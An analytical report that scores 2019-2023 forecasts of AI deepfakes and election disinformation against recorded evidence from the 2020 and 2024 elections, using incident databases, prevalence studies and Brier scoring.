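# Forecasts of AI election disinformation from 2019 to 2023, scored against what happened

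## The forecasts, the elections and the method of scoring

Between 2019 and 2023, politicians, researchers, journalists and security agencies made many forecasts about how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect elections. Software had begun to produce video of events that never took place and speech in other people's voices, and most of the forecasts were that someone, perhaps a rival campaign or a foreign government, would use it to deceive voters. Some forecasts named the election in which this would happen. Those elections are now over, so the forecasts can be checked.

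### Why 2024 was the test

The largest test of the forecasts came in 2024, because so many people voted that year. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.6 billion ballots in 74 national elections. Most countries hold national elections every four or five years, and these cycles coincide once every twenty years. Several governments also fell early, which led to snap elections.

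Cheap generators had reached the public shortly before the 2024 elections. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, on 22 August 2022. Anyone could try it online for free or, as Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, run it at home on a good enough graphics card. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, and ElevenLabs (2023) opened the test version of its lifelike speech generator on 23 January 2023. When Taiwan voted in January 2024, Stable Diffusion had been public for less than a year and a half and the ElevenLabs generator for about a year. Americans voted that November, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared.

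After ChatGPT's launch, many commentators expected a "disinformation nightmare" in 2024, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. Others expected what *Generative Propaganda* (2025) calls a "deepfake deluge", and *Don't Panic Yet*, a critical review of the debate, quotes a 2023 prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon". Most people who looked back on the year found something much milder. The Munich Security Conference (2024) judged the impact through September negligible. But a general verdict like that combines largely unrelated claims. One forecaster expected a fake video on the eve of a vote, another expected foreign propagandists to write better English, and the first can be wrong while the second is right.

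### Terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word used to have a narrower meaning. *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report by Paris and Donovan on the history of doctored footage, used it for video that machine learning had altered to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". NATO StratCom COE's *Deepfakes Primer and Forecast* also includes sound and still images. The difference affects scoring because some of the fakes that caused the most alarm in 2023 and 2024 were sound only, and a forecast of fake video did not predict a fake phone call.

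Paris and Donovan also coined "cheap fake", here written cheapfake, for misleading media made without AI, using Photoshop, a lookalike, a change of speed or a false caption on real footage. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* gives the example of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In May 2019 a video of her, slowed down so that she looked drunk, spread across the large platforms. A cheapfake does not count in favour of somebody who forecast deepfakes, even if it fools millions of people and does similar damage.

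Disinformation is false content spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content regardless of intent. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, and notes that the message may be true. The deception is often about who is speaking. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Foreign states are most often suspected, but governments and parties also run such operations on their own citizens. Because the message may be true, a forecast about influence operations cannot be scored by counting false stories.

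The last term is the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as an AI fake.

### From a fake to a changed vote

A fake can harm an election only if somebody makes it, it spreads, people believe it, and their belief changes votes or trust. These four steps are adapted from Goldstein and colleagues, who list what a propagandist needs in order to use a language model (software that writes text): a model that exists, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that it affects. The first two both concern making the fake, so they are combined here. The effect on the audience is divided into belief and its consequences, since a person can believe an ugly story about a candidate and still vote for that candidate.

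A forecast that depends on four steps is less likely to come true than any one of them. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A forecaster can be right that fakes will be easy to make and will spread, and still be wrong about the election.

Some cases fit the scheme only loosely. An operation that floods a platform with posts to distract people from bad news doesn't have to persuade anyone, as long as readers think ordinary users wrote the posts. Goldstein and colleagues point out that an operation that changes nobody's views may still lead people to doubt credible sources, so the fourth step covers trust as well as votes. The liar's dividend doesn't involve a fake, so it is scored on whether politicians dismissed real evidence as fake and whether anyone believed them.

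Anyone can look at a fake video, and platforms can count its views, but it is harder to measure whether people believed it and hardest to measure whether it changed their votes. Goldstein and colleagues warn that clicks and shares, which researchers usually have to rely on, are poor measures of influence. They cite a study in which Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts showed no substantial change in political attitudes in late 2017. The Munich Security Conference used a cruder check, comparing results with what the polls had led people to expect, and saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election. That check would catch a landslide but miss a half-point shift, which is enough to decide a close race.

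### Forecasts and warnings

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a date, while a warning is a claim only that it could. The two often appear in the same article, and readers remember both as predictions. Benson's *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, from late 2019, opens with a scene in which a fake video of the Democratic candidate goes viral the day before the vote and Donald Trump wins. Benson then writes, "I'm not going to tell you this is something that will happen", which makes the scene a warning that no outcome in 2020 could have refuted. The article also quotes a forecast by Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress, who had written that deepfakes "will influence the 2020 election". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, made a forecast in the opposite direction, telling Benson that he did not think a deepfake would swing the result.

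A headline can also be less definite than the forecast it reports. The Next Web's *Experts warn DeepFakes could influence 2020 US election* (2018) has "could" in its title, but the expert in the piece, the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid, expected such content to start appearing in the 2018 midterms and in the presidential election two years later. He mainly forecast that the fakes would appear, which is a much smaller claim than that they would decide an election.

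Careful authors also mix warnings with forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues call many of their scenarios "possibilities rather than inevitabilities", which makes them warnings. In the same report, they state with high confidence that language models will be useful for influence operations, which is a forecast without a date.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, offers an explanation for why warnings are popular. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), he says pundits have "mastered the art of appearing to go out on a limb" without doing so. They describe a vivid scene and leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. Warnings can also be honest. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance has good reason to warn people, but no reason to say that it will happen.

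### Verdicts and rules

Each forecast receives one of four verdicts:

- Hit: the event happened as stated, by the date.
- Partial hit: part of it happened.
- Miss: it did not happen by the date.
- Unscorable: the wording allows no test.

The scoring uses the forecaster's own words, not the headline an editor put above them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grant-making foundation's review of old forecasts, allows an imprecise forecast to be scored when every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. If the readings disagree, the forecast is unscorable. One of the review's examples is a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" is. Clarke's "influence" has the same problem, since it could mean that some voters saw a deepfake or that a deepfake decided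 who became president. Calling a forecast unscorable does not excuse it, because a forecaster who could not have been wrong did not tell the public much.

Each forecast is scored against the date the forecaster gave. An event that happens two years late still counts as a miss, but later elections, up to the US midterms of November 2026, can show that the forecaster was early rather than simply wrong.

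This report gives separate verdicts on whether AI disinformation would occur and whether it would change the result. Many forecasts combine the two. Ragavan Thurairatnam, co-founder of the AI company Dessa, told Inverse, the magazine that ran Benson's article, that there was "a very high likelihood" that people would use deepfake technology "to actually compromise the election". He could have meant that they would try or that they would succeed. A single fake robocall would be enough to confirm the first reading, but the second needs evidence about votes that hardly ever exists.

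The scoring counts only documented events, which is harder on some forecasts than on others. A fake video with millions of viewers will be noticed, but a covert network that posts text written by a language model may never be discovered. Goldstein and colleagues say that the list of operations platforms have exposed is probably an undercount. A lack of documented cases is therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of a viral video than against a forecast of a covert network.

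Under the scoring rules, an unconditional forecast that failed because people listened to it still counts as a miss. The Munich Security Conference gives the alarm part of the credit for the quiet year, since US states passed laws against election deepfakes and technology companies signed an accord in February 2024 promising to combat deceptive AI content. If that is right, some forecasters helped to make themselves wrong. This is a serious defence, but nobody can know what would have happened in 2024 without the alarm, and early evidence suggested that the companies' efforts were piecemeal. A forecast that something would happen "unless the platforms act" is conditional, and lapses if the platforms act.

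### Scoring a probability

When a forecaster gives a number, a finer measure is available. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts, and it now carries his name. For a yes-or-no event, write the stated probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Suppose two people give their odds on a deepfake scandal before an election, and no scandal comes. The one who said 80% scores (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64, and the one who said 20% scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. Lower is better. Saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. For a run of forecasts the score is the average, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. (The original version in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the errors on both outcomes and so runs from 0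 to 2, exactly double the modern figure.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to f² − 2pf + p. Lower scores are better, and this expression is smallest when f equals p, so either exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

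A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Brier's ten sample forecasts of rain averaged 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so somebody who had said 30% every time would have got a worse score of 0.42, which means the forecaster showed skill. Elections offer few such baselines. In 2019, for example, there was no record of how often deepfakes disrupt votes. A single score also proves little, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and a forecaster who correctly gave it 20% then scores 0.64 on the 0-to-1 version of the scale.

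Few of the forecasts from 2019 to 2023 came with a probability, and verbal descriptions of likelihood are too vague to replace one. In 1961 President Kennedy's military chiefs gave a CIA plan to topple Fidel Castro a "fair chance" of success. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people in a workshop what number that phrase meant, their answers ran from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried inferring a probability from the wording, but Open Philanthropy's reviewer wanted to see the method validated further before relying on it. That caution seems right, because the score depends on the number inferred. If Thurairatnam's "very high likelihood" meant 80%, a failed forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64, and if it meant 99%, the score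 would be 0.98. Brier scores should therefore be used only where the forecaster gave a probability.

### Which forecasts

A forecast qualifies if it concerned AI and deception in elections and a named person or institution made it between 2019 and 2023. Two exceptions fall just outside those years. One is a 2018 bet whose terms, quoted in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), set a closing date and a view count. The other is a survey of 1,490 experts in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), which was published in January 2024, though the experts answered between 4 September and 9 October 2023.

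Polls about worry do not count as forecasts, because people can be very worried about something they think is unlikely. *Don't Panic Yet* cites one poll in which 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about fake content made with AI, and another in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

The choice of forecasts biases the result. People remember the dramatic ones, and writers looking back on 2024 quote "Armageddon" because it sharpens the contrast. A researcher who wrote in 2023 that not much would change got fewer headlines and is harder to find now, so a collection of famous forecasts probably contains more misses than a fair sample of what experts said at the time. Someone defending the forecasters could bias it the other way by collecting the warnings that look prescient. Open Philanthropy's reviewer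 complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting work like this, with each side listing the examples that suit it. Including the sceptics corrects part of the bias, but the collection is still not a fair sample, so its share of hits can't be used to estimate how often experts are right about AI.

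## How much AI deception was recorded in 2024

The first of the four steps from a fake to a changed vote is the easiest to check, because journalists and researchers spent 2024 collecting examples. Three groups tried to collect them worldwide, and their lists have 78, 133 and 215 entries. These are small numbers for so many elections, and many of the entries were not deceptive.

### The worldwide lists

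The magazine WIRED compiled the shortest list. It included a case only if its reporters, other news outlets, researchers or fact-checkers had confirmed that AI was involved, according to its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*. The list covered any kind of political message, including deepfakes of celebrities who seemed to endorse a party, and counted a case that crossed borders once in each country.

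In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 WIRED cases. They classed a clip as deceptive if, for example, it made a candidate appear to say something they had not said. They did not count parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. In one case without deceptive intent, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and used a clone of his voice to read them to voters. In another, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

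Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Some of the coding is debatable. The pair's case-by-case table, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, lists fake pornography of the US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as non-deceptive, along with a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister. But reclassifying ten such cases as deceptive would raise the worldwide total only to 45.

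Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. They priced a voice actor at about $200 an hour and a video editor at about $50. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review of the US campaign by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the magician who cloned President Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 needed 20 minutes and $1. A political consultant can easily afford $200 for one fake, but the difference matters to somebody who has no budget or wants a thousand versions. The estimates also don't establish whether the people who made these fakes would have hired an actor if they hadn't had AI.

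The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, has a longer list, with 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, according to its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*. The *Spitting Images* methodology says the list starts on 1 September 2023, so it includes the fake recordings that spread before Slovakia's election that month. The researchers left out AI-written text, required coverage by international media or a fact-checker, and counted several fakes with the same story as one entry. About 69% of the entries had AI audio, 55% had AI video and 20% had AI images, so forecasters who expected mainly fake video were wrong about the medium. GMF also noted that many of the fakes, especially the images, were not believable.

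The longest of the three lists also has the broadest definition. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, reviewed media reports on all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of them, foreign actors 20% and others 9%. The remaining 46% had no known source.

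The panel classed 69% of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the cases they studied were not deceptive. These figures are not directly comparable, because the panel recorded how reports portrayed each incident and Kapoor and Narayanan judged what the maker intended. Journalists are also more likely to write up a harmful use of AI than a dull one. IPIE (2025) said in its press release that it had counted all reported political uses, including voter targeting, but other people leave out this definition when they quote the number. For example, *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, presents all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation.

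Two American collections are consistent with the WIRED coding. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a database of political deepfakes and cheapfakes. Tuquero reports that most of the deepfakes in it were satire and that the next most common aim was to damage somebody's reputation. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, the last report in a US policy group's series on the election, started from about 46,000 American news articles. The researchers read those whose titles recurred across several websites, a method that can find only stories that several outlets ran. They found 19 incidents, eight of which did not involve generative AI despite talk that they did.

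### AI's share of false claims

To measure how common AI fakes were among false claims, someone has to collect false claims of every kind, not just AI fakes, and count how many involved AI.

The News Literacy Project, an American group that teaches people to check what they read, collected 941 viral falsehoods about the presidential race and found AI in 6% of them, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was making a claim without evidence. An earlier tally in its *Track the trends* had 45 AI examples among 672, or 7%, so AI's share did not grow as the collection did. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the project's finding that cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI content. That ratio is lower than the 6% might suggest because many of the falsehoods used no doctored media.

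For Bangladesh, which voted in January 2024, they give a ratio of more than 20 cheapfakes to each deepfake. The country voted again in February 2026. Raso, in *2026 election misinformation trends*, counted 1,185 pieces of political misinformation that nine fact-checking organisations had debunked. Nearly half concerned the election directly, and about 12% of those involved AI. A ratio above 20 to 1 means that AI accounted for less than 5% of the fakes, so its share seems to have more than doubled in two years, although the first figure is a share of fakes and the second a share of debunked election misinformation.

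Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the lowest figure. Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the election periods in the United States, India, Indonesia, the European Union and several other places. Meta's outside fact-checking partners made the ratings (Axios, *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, 2024).

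Clegg compared political AI content with fact-checked misinformation on every subject, including health rumours and ordinary hoaxes, so his figure is not the share of election misinformation that was AI-made. If politics were a fifth of what the partners debunked, an overall figure just under 1% would mean that almost 5% of the political part was AI-made, which is close to the News Literacy Project's 6%. Clegg gave no underlying numbers, so nobody outside Meta can calculate the actual share, and the company had an interest in a low result.

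### AI images on X

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured how much AI content circulated on X, formerly Twitter, whether or not it was false. They collected 24.7 million posts that matched election keywords between 1 July and 30 September 2024, with about 2.5 million images. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, whether each image was AI-generated. For text, they trained a classifier on posts from the 2020 election and AI imitations of them. These methods classified 12.33% of images and 1.37% of texts as AI-generated. GPT-4o gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images, so the image share is roughly 275,000 pictures in three months.

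The detector's mistakes matter more when most images are real. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that a human check of 2,000 images put false positives at 6.5% and false negatives at 1.6%, but its wording allows two readings of the first number. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6.5% of real images and missed 1.6% of AI images, it would flag 0.984p + 0.065(1 − p) of the total, where p is the true share of AI images. Setting this equal to the published share of 0.1233 gives a p of about 0.063, or roughly half the published figure. If 6.5% is instead the proportion of flagged images that were real, the true share stays close to 12%.

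The text figure is even less reliable. If the classifier wrongly flagged one human-written post in a hundred, most of the 1.37% would be errors.

Candidates used AI too. Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025, and their detectors flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images and 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as AI content. AI use rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. These figures cover all AI content, so a policy page drafted with a chatbot counts the same as a fake photograph.

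### Why the shares differ

| Source | Counted as AI | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg | Fact-checked AI content on politics and social topics | All fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms in major elections of 2024 | Under 1% |
| News Literacy Project | Falsehoods that used AI | 941 viral falsehoods about the US presidential race | 6% |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Images that a detector flagged, deceptive or not | 104,562 images from US candidates, 2023 to 2025 | 6.1% |
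| Chen and colleagues | Images that a detector flagged, deceptive or not | About 2.5 million images in election posts on X, July to September 2024 | 12.33% |

The X study counts every image that a detector flags. A list of incidents includes an image only if somebody notices it, suspects AI, and persuades a journalist or fact-checker that it deserves a story. To count as misinformation, the image must also support a false claim.

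In September 2024, for example, Trump and his running mate JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. AI pictures and memes about the claim then spread widely online, as Tuquero describes. Any that appeared in the X sample counted separately, while the Abundance Institute recorded all the Springfield images as a single incident. A cartoonish picture of a cat would still raise the percentage on X, though few people would have mistaken it for a news photograph.

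The same gap appears in Bangladesh. Raso's figures imply that fact-checkers debunked roughly 70 AI fakes about the 2026 election in ten weeks. But Islam reports that Dismislab, the Bangladeshi research group that published both articles, documented more than 800 AI-generated videos in the first half of January alone. Dismislab had searched for AI videos, which campaigns are legally allowed to use.

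Forecasts that AI pictures would become common in political argument were therefore right, at least on X, but the evidence goes against forecasts that AI would supply most of the false claims.

### What the counts miss

Researchers can't see most private messages. GMF found that many of the deepfakes it listed first spread through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts, so they reached the list only because somebody passed them on. Fortune (2024) also noted that Telegram's encrypted chats are hard to monitor. In India, Meta and a group of fact-checkers opened a WhatsApp tipline where users could send suspicious clips, but a tipline depends on people doubting what they receive.

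AI-written text is also hard to count because it lacks telltale signs such as strange hands or an unnatural voice. GMF excluded it. Detection software works better on long passages than on short ones. The detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues used needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they advise caution about its results for X posts.

The most convincing fakes are the least likely to have been recorded. WIRED acknowledges that its method favours cases that are easy to identify. For images, Gueorguieva and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, which in a trial missed about a third of the pictures that the X study had labelled as AI. Their detectors also flagged nothing from 48% of the 129 candidates they found who had reported paying for AI tools. Much of that money went on software for calling and texting voters, which leaves no trace on a website, so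 48% is not the detectors' failure rate.

Campaigns seldom disclose their use of AI. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), which helped to study elections in six countries, notes that political actors often have no incentive to do so. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked by hand 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or label from the platform on any of them.

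Coverage by country is also uneven. The United States accounts for 24 of WIRED's 78 cases and 36 of GMF's 133, but the United Kingdom for only four of GMF's. GMF concentrated on English-language media, which probably lowers its counts for much of Africa and Asia but cannot explain the low British count. The technology publication Rest of World started its own tracker in April 2024 because newsrooms were likely to concentrate on the US, the UK and the EU, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The ten countries where IPIE found no incidents may have had no AI fakes, or too few reporters looking for them.

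Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may be missing many entries, but point out that other databases found similar totals. That agreement is weak evidence that few are missing, because GMF's database also relied on news reports and fact-checks and would tend to miss the same fakes.

The ratios are more reliable than the totals. If fact-checkers miss cheapfakes and AI fakes equally often, the ratio of seven cheapfakes to one AI fake is unaffected. They may well miss a larger share of AI fakes, since a slowed or miscaptioned video usually has an original they can find and an invented one has none. But the two kinds would have been equally common in the US campaign only if an AI fake was one-seventh as likely as a cheapfake to end up in the collection.

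### Reach and effect

Each entry counts once, however many people saw it. The Abundance Institute's last update covers a set of fake FBI videos about election fraud, which had fewer than 7,000 views. It also covers a video with millions of views in which a man posed as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and accused him of misconduct. The experts The Washington Post consulted thought the man was probably an actor, not a deepfake.

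Prevalence figures have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found that 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them, so a large total can come from a small group of enthusiasts. They did not measure how many people saw the images. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the campaign, found that being a meme predicted likes and comments better than being AI-made, although AI memes got especially high engagement.

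Researchers at the LSE came closer to measuring exposure. They set up dummy accounts in four countries, followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users, and checked the feeds daily, collecting 402 pieces of visual misinformation of all kinds. This shows what a partisan might have come across, but not whether it changed anyone's opinions.

None of these methods measures the last two steps, whether people believed the content and what happened as a result. IPIE says that the impact of AI on a particular election remains difficult to measure. The Abundance Institute went further and reported no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or the outcome of the US election. But it drew its 19 incidents from news coverage, and even ten times as many would not have shown how anybody voted.

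## A fake video or recording released just before a vote

Many forecasters cared most about timing, but a list of incidents gives every fake the same weight whenever it appeared. They expected one convincing clip, released too late for anyone to refute, to decide a close election. Common Dreams' *New Report Warns of Deepfakes and Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2019) quotes an example that John Feffer, a foreign-policy writer, gave in June 2019. A video appears on 2 November 2020, the day before the presidential election, and "the damage is done before damage control can even begin".

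### How a late fake could tip a close race

The argument starts from how few votes decide some elections. Joe Biden won the popular vote in 2020 by more than 7 million, but Hetzner (2024) points out that a combined margin of 44,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin kept Donald Trump from a tie in the electoral college. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so about 22,000 people switching in the right places could have produced that tie.

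In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) discussed the French presidential election of 2017, when Russian hackers released files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, some of them altered. They argued that the operation failed because the hackers were easy to trace, Macron's team had planted false documents to confuse them, the material was dull, and it came out early enough for journalists to find the flaws. They concluded that a more damaging fake, released as the polls opened, could have worked.

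They also gave reasons why a correction would lag behind. People pass on what others seem to believe, they prefer to share news that is negative and new, and their feeds show them what they already agree with. In one Twitter study they cite, users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. In a Facebook study, people who had read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it.

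A fake scandal changes votes only if it reaches people who are still open to persuasion, and many of those who would believe it already oppose the candidate. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In the first, people saw an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal, presented as a deepfake video, a fake recording, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfake video deceived people no more than the other versions did, and people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party.

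A fake released on the last day also comes too late to influence people who have already voted. In the 2020 US election, about 100 million people, nearly two-thirds of voters, cast their ballots before election day.

### The bet of 2018

In 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on the ethics of AI, bet on whether a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views that year before anyone debunked it. Other researchers took sides too. According to Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the "yes" camp would win Manhattans and the "no" camp tiki drinks.

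Hwang, the sceptic, agreed that there seemed to be an obvious motive to use the technology, but asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?" No such video had appeared by the end of the year, so the "yes" side's forecast was a miss. In December Hwang wrote in Undark (2018) that deepfakes had played no part in the US midterms, and InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that they had affected the vote.

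The bet was unusually easy to score, but its terms didn't mention votes, so the "yes" side could have won without any effect on an election. Even on those terms, the "yes" side would rarely have won in later years. The 2024 video that accused Tim Walz of misconduct had enough views, but the man in it was probably an actor rather than an AI fake.

### What politicians and researchers said about 2020

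On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee (2019) held an open hearing on deepfakes. KQED reported that its chairman, Adam Schiff, imagined a foreign state faking a video of a candidate accepting a bribe. Citron, a witness, asked the members to picture a shocking fake on the night before a tight election, when nobody could undo the result. Earlier that year Senator Marco Rubio had said that threatening the United States once took aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but that a realistic fake video would now be enough.

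Most of these statements were warnings. Schiff called the prospect for 2020 "nightmarish" and wanted the social media companies to write rules immediately, "not in 2021 after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections", according to CBS News' *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence amid national security concerns*. His warning depended on the companies not acting, and Facebook and Twitter wrote rules in early 2020, so it can't be scored.

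Citron made a firmer forecast in an article the same year, writing that it was "only a matter of time" before "maliciously manipulated or fabricated content" about a major presidential candidate surfaced in 2020. This was a hit, but "manipulated or fabricated" covers cheapfakes as well as deepfakes. In August 2020, for example, FactCheck.org exposed a video edited to make Biden look lost. Citron added that within months it "may be impossible" to tell real videos from fake ones, which counts as a warning.

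Chesney and Citron made the strongest claim in their law review article, where they wrote that such fakes, if executed and timed well enough, are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Because the forecast had no date, the 2020 election could not refute it. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it could be true even if a late fake were very unlikely to tip any particular election. If each close election had a 1 in 200 chance of being tipped by a late fake, the chance that at least one of 200 close elections would be tipped is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it would rise with every further close election.

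In one poll, 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that somebody would use deepfakes to mislead voters in 2020 (Meneses, 2021, *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*).

### The 2020 election

Very little of this happened. A month before the vote, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* reported that deepfakes had not arrived because selective editing and plain lies had "worked just fine". Two days before the vote, Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, wrote in VentureBeat that deepfakes had made "little more than a cameo". One of his examples was a clip of Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump had shared.

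Other AI videos were openly fake. In advertisements by the campaign group RepresentUs, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans they were damaging their own democracy without foreign help. A clip of the Republican congressman Matt Gaetz looked like "an old PlayStation cutscene", according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes were going to change everything. And then they didn’t* (2021). After the election, Matthew Ferraro, a former CIA analyst, said in Code and Dagger's *Deepfakes Didn't Disrupt the Presidential Election, But What's Next?* (2020) that the fear had been real and that many people were relieved.

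The most serious AI deception of the campaign involved a 64-page dossier on the alleged Chinese business links of Biden's son Hunter. It circulated in October 2020 under the name of Martin Aspen, an investigator who did not exist. Software had generated the face in his photograph. This was not a deepfake as defined here, because it did not show a real person appearing to say or do anything. The dossier would have been just as false with a stolen photograph.

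Some observers postponed the forecast to the next election. In his InformationWeek article about 2018, Grossman wrote that the next election could be different. In 2020, after two elections without a damaging deepfake, he wrote that it was "likely only a matter of time" before deepfakes affected one.

### Paul Barrett's eight predictions

The fullest set of predictions for 2020 came in September 2019 from Paul Barrett, the deputy director of a centre for business and human rights at NYU Stern, New York University's business school. *Desinformação e as Eleições de 2020* (Barrett, 2019), a Portuguese version of his report, lists eight predictions, with deepfakes first. Barrett found it surprising that no serious deepfake had yet appeared in American politics. As evidence of demand, he cited the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, which had more than three million views within days. That was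 above the threshold in Hwang's bet, though the video didn't use AI.

Patrick Warren, an economist who studies social media, told Barrett that nobody needed deepfakes, because many people only want confirmation of what they already believe. Barrett replied that Warren might be right about committed voters, but that a series of genuine-looking videos on the eve of the vote could still have an effect.

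Five of the eight predictions say that something "will" happen. The other three say only that it "could" or "may", so they are warnings.

| Prediction for 2020 | Wording | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes show candidates saying or doing things they never did | will | Partial hit | A few clips showed candidates, but most people understood them as fakes |
| Domestic disinformation is more common than foreign | will | Hit | American politicians, influencers and partisan outlets spread most of the prominent false claims about the vote |
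| Clients hire companies to produce disinformation | will | Hit | In October 2020 Facebook banned Rally Forge, a US marketing firm that ran fake accounts |
| Instagram is the preferred channel for false memes | will | Unscorable | The prediction has no measure for comparing platforms |
| Voter suppression is a main goal of partisan disinformation | will | Unscorable | "One of the main goals" sets no threshold |
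| People misuse WhatsApp to spread falsehoods | may | Unscorable | A warning |
| Foreign operators draw unwitting Americans into rallies | could | Unscorable | A warning |
| Iran and China join Russia in spreading disinformation | may | Unscorable | A warning, and half right: US intelligence agencies later found that Iran ran a covert campaign against Trump and that China held back |

Whether Barrett's deepfake forecast came true depends on whether a clip has to fool people to count as disinformation. The Biden and Gaetz clips satisfy a literal reading of the forecast, since both men were candidates and neither had done what the clips showed. But Barrett was listing forms of deception, and neither clip fooled many people. His two clearly correct forecasts required no new technology. He had evidence that both trends were already under way, and he expected them to continue.

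He also gave reasons to doubt his own item about WhatsApp. The app had fewer than 60 million adult users in the United States, and most of them used it for private conversations, unlike voters in Brazil and India, who forwarded political messages to large groups. The item was listed under the heading "our predictions", but it belonged on a list of things to watch.

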